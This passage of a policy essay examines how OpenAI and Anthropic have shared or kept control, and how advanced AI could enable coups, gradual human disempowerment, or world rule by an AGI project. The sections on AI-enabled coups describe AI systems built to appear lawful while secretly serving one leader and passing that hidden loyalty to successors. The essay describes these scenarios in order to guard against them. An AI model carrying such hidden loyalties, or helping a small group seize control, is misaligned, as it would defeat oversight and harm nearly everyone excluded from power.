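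That April OpenAI published a charter promising to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Euronews (2026) quotes its best-known line, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise was more specific than those most holders of power have made, but the charter gave nobody outside OpenAI a way to enforce it.

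In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns and put it under the nonprofit's board. Most directors held no shares, and the directors chose their own successors. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

### The dismissal of November 2023

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

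The board had the legal authority to remove the leader at once, as Myerson's model requires of a strong court. But Myerson's captains also supply the force that keeps a leader in power, whereas OpenAI's directors supplied nothing that the company needed from day to day. The company depended on its staff and Microsoft, and they wanted Altman back. Many employees had a financial reason as well as loyalty, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

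The directors may have weakened their own position by telling the staff very little about their reasons. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, so the episode does not prove that a nonprofit board can never overrule an AI company. It does show that the right to dismiss someone is of little use if the staff will leave with him.

### What two attorneys general obtained

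Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than investors would provide under the old structure. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

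OpenAI could not simply do this, because it had begun as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, are responsible for protecting charitable assets, and both could have gone to court. OpenAI dropped the first plan in May 2025. In October they allowed a second, under which the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove every director.

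Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts twenty concessions that OpenAI made to the two attorneys general. It thinks the most important is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

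The attorneys general also gave themselves a continuing role. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the Foundation's board must report to them twice a year and senior people at the company every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its rights over the company. If OpenAI breaks the conditions, the attorneys general can go to court. Both are elected, so the conditions limit the company and also give elected officials oversight of it.

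Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's attempt to assert itself in 2023 is weak evidence against his view, because the attempt failed. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, was more favourable. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which might have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worried that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

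OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the Foundation's board from the company's. It agreed that within a year the Foundation would have at least two directors who were not also on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's meetings without a vote. But under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the safety committee steps in.

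Musk meanwhile tried to enforce the original promises himself, suing in 2024 on the grounds that Altman and the others had betrayed the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The case put many of the founders' emails on the public record, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In practice, enforcement still depends mainly on the attorneys general.

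California's SB 53, which applies to both companies, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law required so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies still decide what their plans say, but breaking a promise they could once have quietly dropped can now lead to large fines.

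### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, never a charity, so no attorney general had comparable power over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, which excludes people who are affected but hold no shares.

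ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, cites experts who think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that when Musk offered far more for Twitter than advisers thought it was worth, its directors could not have refused just because they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation, which is Anthropic's legal form, could have weighed that concern. The form therefore allows directors to turn down money but doesn't require them to.

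Much then depends on who the directors are. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock whose only use is to elect and remove directors. The original design, summarised in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), let the trust choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

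Anthropic kept to the principle of a gradual transfer, and by 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats. In practice, the Trust sometimes had less power than this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, points out that one of the four seats was empty that October, after a resignation in May. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the rules at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

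The listing in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. Before it, holders of ordinary stock elected two of them and outside investors elected one. Now a single share held jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of all three. If a majority of the founders agree, the other shareholders cannot outvote them, and Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' voting power by issuing more stock. Members of the public can buy ordinary shares, but according to the filing they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions. If the founders cannot form a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three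 founders for 90 days, which would require five of the seven to leave.

The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, one of the Trust's four seats is subject to a special rule. If the Trust appoints the director for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The Trust is therefore sure of only three seats, as are the founders, and in a serious dispute the employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

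*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the Trust currently has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust influences the company through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. The company must also notify it before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

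The trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first ones. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are experienced and have little to gain from Anthropic's profits, but nobody outside the company and the Trust helped appoint them. Until shortly before the listing, outsiders also could not read all the rules the trustees worked under. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the Trust's terms remained undisclosed.

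### A promise to pause

Anthropic also tried to bind itself in writing. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training more capable models. According to the original wording, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Supporters compared it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

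In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that did not commit it to pausing development unilaterally. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The company promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for reducing those risks.

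Kaplan makes a serious argument that if Anthropic had paused while less careful companies continued, the world might have been no safer, and Anthropic would have lost influence over how others behaved. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The difference was that keeping the promise now meant giving up more. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and no customer, court or government had a right to object, so the policy depended on the company continuing to agree with it.

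The new policy is more honest because it makes plain that the leaders will decide, but it gives outsiders less to quote against them. Portugal's officers and the KMT both made promises that their opponents later used against them, and the old pause commitment was specific enough to be used the same way.

### What the public was asked

Both companies have invited ordinary people to help decide how AI should behave. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Almost a thousand teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that these experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions".

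OpenAI's later work, which it calls collective alignment, was more closely tied to its products. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world to rank answers to questions on which people's values differ. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

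Anthropic's 2023 experiment went further in one respect, because the public wrote the rules for an actual model. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for groups to make decisions about technology. They recruited about a thousand Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on proposed principles for an AI and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

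The organisers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across opinion groups, and reworded them so that a model could learn from them. About half the ideas in the resulting list were also in Anthropic's own list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

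Anthropic then trained two small models, identical except that one learned from Anthropic's constitution and the other from the public's. They did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

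The experiment was less informative about disagreement, because principles that divided the groups did not make the final list. Some participants, for example, wanted an AI to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and others wanted the opposite. Leaving out such questions may be sensible for a small test, but politics is mostly about them. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, and later added one principle from the public's version, on respect for disability rights, when it trained the Claude 3 models.

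Garrison Lovely, a journalist who opposes the race to build AGI, thinks such exercises are little more than market research. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. The experiments deserve more credit than that, since market research rarely lets its subjects write the rules for a product or publishes the results. But Lovely is right that the companies decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

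Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to collect far more input. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities by three methods. They discussed it directly with AI agents, sent an agent to argue for them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct discussion.

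In separate simulations, agents achieved more of their goals when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. An AI model wrote the final policy in every discussion, and in the experiment with people that model was Google's. A company that used this method to make real decisions would need to let outsiders examine the drafting model and the agents' instructions. Otherwise the company could affect the result without anyone noticing, even if every participant had an agent.

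### Who decides what is legitimate

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic". The reasoning is that tyrants have needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and AI could make those people unnecessary, so Claude should refuse as they might have done. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the power to account, and whether those using it act openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

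No holder in the historical cases gave its own instruments an order like this. If it works, Anthropic's leaders will have trouble using Claude for a coup. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, trains Claude on it and can change both. The document also lets the company's official processes decide when different parties disagree about safety, on the grounds that current law makes Anthropic responsible for Claude. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, while some specialised models follow other rules. The order may be a useful obstacle to a rogue employee, or even to a chief executive acting alone, but it is a much weaker obstacle to the company acting through its normal procedures.

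OpenAI's 2026 principles are shorter and more general. Altman promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and to be open about when, how and why the principles change. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and rival projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The principles do not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival, and this expectation is vaguer, though it replaces nothing in law. Altman does not say what body would make the democratic decisions he wants or when it should exist.

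Lovely collected several of Amodei's remarks on sharing control. In February 2026 Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do it yet because legislation is so slow. In September a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was open to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratic governments, though not necessarily a handover, and thought it would take years.

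OpenAI raises a similar concern in its principles for national security partnerships, where it acknowledges that nobody elected it but warns that powerful AI in any government's hands could threaten the checks on that government. The companies' concern is reasonable, since an elected president with a superintelligence might not need to face another election. But their argument also leaves them in charge until they judge that a suitable successor has appeared. The United States took the same position when it ruled out handing control of the internet's root to any other government.

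The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that leaders of rival companies were objecting. Critics also cited an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

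An old slide and anonymous accounts of colleagues' opinions are poor evidence of what Amodei believes, and his published writing supports his reply. Lovely's objection is harder to answer. Like Lazar and Pascal, he thinks the public should have decided first whether to build AGI at all. He asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would vote to build a technology meant to replace its labour. Lovely is sure it would not, but this is only a prediction, and neither company has proposed a way to test it.

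In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) suggests one reason the question seldom comes up. He compared 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei and found that both men treat AGI as more or less inevitable and their own role as necessary, while conceding some risks. Readers who accept this can discuss how to steer AGI but not whether to have it. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett did not study whether they persuaded anyone. Amodei has since argued for the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, which implies that people can choose at least its pace.

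### Which powers have left the companies' hands

| Test question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who held control? | A self-selecting nonprofit board in law, but it could not act against Altman, staff and investors together | The founders, with investors holding one board seat until the listing |
| What did it promise, and by when? | To avoid concentrating power and to have democratic decisions; no date | A board mostly chosen by the Trust, in stages; democratic governance of AI, no date |
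| Who could refuse or punish it? | Two attorneys general, staff, investors and suppliers | Staff, suppliers and the Trust; governments under general law |
| What power passed, and to whom? | Notice of changes and agreed conditions, to the attorneys general | The choice of most directors, to the Trust, with employees deciding one seat in a dispute |
| Could the holder take it back? | Not lawfully without a likely court case | Not alone |
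| Did those excluded accept it? | Nobody has asked them | Nobody has asked them |

The sixth row is stark because users in the public-input exercises could accept or reject principles for a model's behaviour, but had no say in who should run the company, including its directors.

Anthropic's Trust has the largest formal power that any holder of control has given up. Its trustees can choose people whom the founders would not have chosen, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties. But the Trust is a committee of five that picks its own members, more like a panel of judges with no legislature above them than a wider body in which the people affected take part. Meanwhile the listing moved power towards the founders, who took over the seat that outside investors had filled.

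The more important change at OpenAI was in outside oversight. The attorneys general can take the company to court over its mission, though they do not run it. They answer to voters in two states with about 40 million people, roughly half a percent of the world's population. Everyone else depends on how those officials interpret the interests of humanity.

The timing of these changes fits the pressure version of the claim. OpenAI made its concessions when it needed two officials not to object to a deal worth many billions of dollars. Anthropic set up its Trust while it was small and still had to establish a reputation, as Myerson would expect of a leader who still needs recruits. It gave up the pause commitment, which nobody else could enforce, once keeping it had become burdensome. Anthropic's employees gained a formal vote but its users did not, though OpenAI's employees had shown in 2023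 that a workforce can exert influence without one.

OpenAI's case also complicates the usual argument from path dependence. Because its founders set it up as a charity, the company was harder to restructure, and elected officials had leverage over it ten years later. The founders had not planned for charity law to be used this way, and OpenAI first tried to end the nonprofit's control. A company that starts out for profit gives the public no such leverage, even if its mission statement sounds similar.

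## Whether advanced AI removes the pressure to share control, and which safeguards could replace it

OpenAI's staff could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Similar dependence lay behind many of the historical handovers. Portugal's radical officers could not command the troops who sided with the moderates, and the EZLN relied on villagers for food, recruits and silence. If AI could do for a holder what these people did, people in their position would have much less to withhold. Under the pressure version of the claim, we should then expect fewer handovers, unless something else could make the holder keep its word.

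### Power without helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which spreads power through society regardless of the law. AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, weapons development and cyber attack could end this dependence. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

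Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI project could build systems that seem to serve the law but secretly serve that leader, and have those systems build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to seize the rest.

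Pinochet could not set aside his defeat in the 1988 plebiscite because the other members of the junta refused him emergency powers. If the army had consisted of machines loyal to him, their refusal would have mattered much less. Davidson and colleagues expect that a new ruler could replace striking workers with AI, so strikes would also lose much of their force.

The ruler could even use AI to replace the people who had helped with the coup. Myerson's captains were protected because their leader would need them again in the next battle, but these helpers would not be. Helpers who foresee this should refuse to take part, or should first insist on a body that can remove the leader. Engineers and officers therefore have the most leverage before AI can do their jobs, but they may also find it hardest then to believe that it ever will.

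### States that no longer need their people

People could lose their influence without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests fairly reliably only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

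Each step could seem sensible to those taking it. A company might replace staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might automate because it is short of money. Organizations that hold back lose ground to those that automate. As people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies enriched by AI would have more money to influence both the state and the voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

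In the earlier example of a broken promise, partners could make the holder keep a promise of 40 because they could withhold 60. If AI took over work worth 50 of that 60, they could withhold only 10, and the promise would fail even though the holder's intentions had not changed.

Governments also stay answerable to their citizens for reasons other than economic dependence. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one even though oil gave the state a great deal of money that did not come from taxing wages. This suggests that strong institutions can survive some loss of citizens' economic leverage, and that it matters whether they exist before the windfall. But Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it is only a mild test of what Kulveit and his colleagues fear.

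Overseers may keep their legal powers but lose the ability to use them. Suppose a parliamentary committee must approve the rules for an AI system that writes its own successors. If the committee's members cannot follow the system's work, they will have to ask its developer, or another AI, whether anything is wrong. Michels observed that party members came to depend on officials who understood law and finance better than they did. A member with enough time could learn these subjects, but people may be unable to learn quickly enough to check a superintelligence unaided.

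People may also come to depend on whoever controls advanced AI for protection. If AI can find weaknesses in important software or guide drones to a target, defenders will need AI too. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. Eventually every military could depend wholly on AI for protection from the others. A country that rented this protection from a foreign company could hardly threaten to stop cooperating with it.

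### An estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous November post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave a 60 percent chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk from these paths at about 14 percent.

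The estimate combines the author's direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses, and the ranges are wide. Nobody can check it against past cases, because no small group has ever controlled a superintelligence. The comparison between the routes is more useful than the total. The two routes with the highest estimated probabilities are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 percent.

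Davidson estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next thirty years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is lower than the previous estimate, but the two do not contradict each other because they cover different periods and outcomes, and a small group could gain control without a coup.

The remaining 77 percent includes outcomes without pluralistic governance. A ruling class of five thousand people would fall outside nonplus's threshold, but everyone else might still have no say. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* instead defines concentration by whether a small group has severely disempowered most people in a way that has become entrenched. This criterion is more relevant to a handover but harder to quantify.

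### Who could still say no

The figure for company leaders is low because nonplus thinks a company's own government would notice the danger and could use its power to stop it. The United States showed some of this power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

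Governments may also choose not to use this power. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In a critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports under it or can impose sanctions. Even a government that steps in may keep the AI for its own leader, which helps explain why most of nonplus's total involves a head of government.

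Competitors are another check. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, so customers can switch between them fairly easily. Being that close would offer less protection in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. If the leader were three months ahead and progress became ten times faster, its rivals would lack advances that used to take two and a half years. They might reach the leader's current level three months later, but the leader could use those months to stop them.

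Making advanced chips also depends on several countries. Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and materials and equipment from Japan and elsewhere. These countries could refuse to supply a holder that broke its promises. AI cannot replace a foreign factory as easily as it replaces an office worker. But existing chips would keep running, so a refusal would work best while the holder still needed more chips and could not yet make its own.

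Institutions may also adopt AI too slowly for anyone to replace people quickly. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who had leverage because the state still needed them. Some governments now want to go much further, including the United Arab Emirates, which plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years.

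Gunitsky, a political scientist, doubts that a ruler can escape dependence in this way. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the machines, and the ruler cannot judge their work. They could delay a warning or alter what the ruler sees, much as Rome's Praetorian Guard could abandon one emperor for another. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government let those who stayed defer military service and subsidised their mortgages. Most autocracies will also have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will run the large data centre that the Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi, which gives Washington some influence over it.

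This is a good argument against expecting automation to free dictators from depending on other people soon. It applies less well to AGI, which by definition can do essentially all intellectual work, including the engineers'. Gunitsky limits the argument to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves. Even if the argument holds, a few dozen engineers would probably use their leverage to win concessions for themselves. Myerson's captains likewise protected one another and had little reason to admit anyone else.

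AI could also help citizens. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This could make elections work better and help an opposition organise. But Pinochet's opponents also needed some of his colleagues to enforce the result of the vote, and better information does not provide such people.

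Together, these checks make a sudden seizure of power by one company fairly unlikely while progress is gradual. They protect less well against a government and its leading company acting together, especially if AI has already replaced many of the people who might resist.

### How an AI project could become a government

A Forethought note favouring an interim arrangement explains how a project could come to govern the world without intending to. Somebody has to decide what an AGI should do when its instructions are unclear, and who may change those instructions. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly improves into a superintelligence, the board controls the most powerful thing in the world. Forethought speculates that the superintelligence could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else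 from building a rival.

This outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. Progress might hit bottlenecks or rivals might soon catch up, and governments could then adjust. If the outcome did occur, a company's board would be a particularly poor ruler, because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for political power. A single government could also become autocratic, so Forethought prefers several.

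Putting several governments in charge of an AI project weakens the outside checks on it. Forethought notes that other countries could restrain a single-country project by threatening war or refusing to supply chip-making components. A broad coalition would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. States that could have pressed the project from outside would now be part of it, so its own rules would have to provide much of the restraint.

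### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such rules in unusual detail, using Intelsat as its model. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

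Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These would include which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With nine founders, at least six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

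The founders' veto matters because the eight founders other than the United States would have only 15 percent between them, less than half of what they would need to block a decision by votes alone. But the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal omits the veto and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could also gain a larger proportion of the votes without buying more of the project. Companies and private investors can buy from the 23 percent left for newcomers, but their shares carry no votes. If the project counts only the votes of countries, every share a company buys raises the United States' proportion.

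| | Ownership | Votes if countries buy the whole 23 percent | Votes if companies and individuals buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.0 | 52.0 | 67.5 |
| Eight other founders | 15.0 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Countries in good standing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Countries that buy in later | 23.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

In the last column, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes (52 ÷ 77). Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The table also assumes that countries in good standing can vote with the shares they receive. If they cannot, private buyers would need to buy only a little over half of the 23 percent for the United States to reach two thirds. Restoring the founders' veto or setting a fixed limit on any country's votes, such as the 40 percent limit Intelsat eventually adopted, would prevent this.

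The plan also gives the members physical means of stopping one another. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leader of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

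These powers are the best part of the proposal because they don't depend on whoever controls the AI needing anyone's labour. A Dutch minister could still refuse to unlock a model after AI had replaced every Dutch engineer. But the powers would work only while the project relied on the data centres and models they covered. The founders would need the right to inspect new facilities and bring them under the same rules, and they would need to insist on that right while the United States still needed them.

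It also matters whether one founder could use the switches alone. If New Zealand could shut down the project by itself, the United States would probably refuse to join. An outsider could gain great power by bribing or threatening one small government. Requiring several founders to agree would make the switches harder to misuse but slower to use in an emergency.

### What happens when the interim ends

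The draft treaty is explicitly interim, and members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If there is doubt about whether AGI has arrived, a committee of experts decides. This deadline is more precise than the one for Sun Yat-sen's period of tutelage, which was to last until the country was ready. However, the choice of experts would become very important.

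Five years is a short time to design a government for the world. If progress is as fast as Forethought fears, a board that controlled a superintelligence for that long could change the balance of power many times over before the talks had to end. Forethought wants to wait because people will understand the problem better later and will have AI to help them think about it, which is a good reason not to settle everything now. But that AI would belong to the project whose future they were discussing, so each side would need advice from systems that the project did not control.

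The draft has no penalty for missing the deadline. Intelsat's members reached their permanent agreement without one, though late, because Europe could leave and build its own satellites. A country that left an AGI project after it had succeeded might have no such alternative.

The strongest member should therefore lose something if the members fail to agree. At the deadline, for example, the American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40 percent, and the project could lose its authority to train new models until members agreed. Shutting everything down would be a less effective penalty, because hospitals and power grids might depend on the AI by then, and the other members would hesitate to carry out a threat that hurt their own people as much as it hurt the strongest member.

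### Why the United States might accept limits

Forethought thinks the United States could gain from joining the international project. Other countries would share the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee it a supply of chips. Joining would also remove most of its competitors. If these benefits did not persuade it, the other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI".

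Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely at present. Countries might take much greater risks, however, if they believed AGI was close and would leave them powerless. They would also bargain better if they formed a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Forethought adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

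This makes the plan easier to start but also weakens it. A country that accepts the rules because they hardly limit it has not shown that it will accept stricter ones later. The founders' veto over major decisions would be the most valuable concession, but also the one American negotiators would have most reason to resist.

### The people outside the coalition

The nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population. Forethought calls this unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get real international control. Taiwan makes the chips but is not a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Taiwan could therefore put heavy pressure on the project by withholding chips before it succeeded, but would have no founder's veto afterwards.

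Other countries would be in good standing if they did not train frontier models without permission or attack members. They would receive cheap access to some AI, promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 percent of ownership set aside for them. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally between countries and half by population. Kenya would get roughly 0.06 percent, and India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, about 1 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the governing board, so nearly all of these countries would receive money but no seat. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade.

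The Forethought note on world government defends the exclusion partly with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 percent of respondents approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 percent in the countries likely to join the project. These results are a poor reason to deny citizens of authoritarian states any way to gain a say, especially since nearly a third of respondents in the favoured countries gave the same answer. They may, however, be a reason to keep authoritarian governments from controlling a superintelligence.

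Forethought also wants voting shares to be fixed. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens, so one vote per person could let it take over. But Forethought recognises that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time. Regular reviews would help, provided the members that had gained from the old shares could not veto every change.

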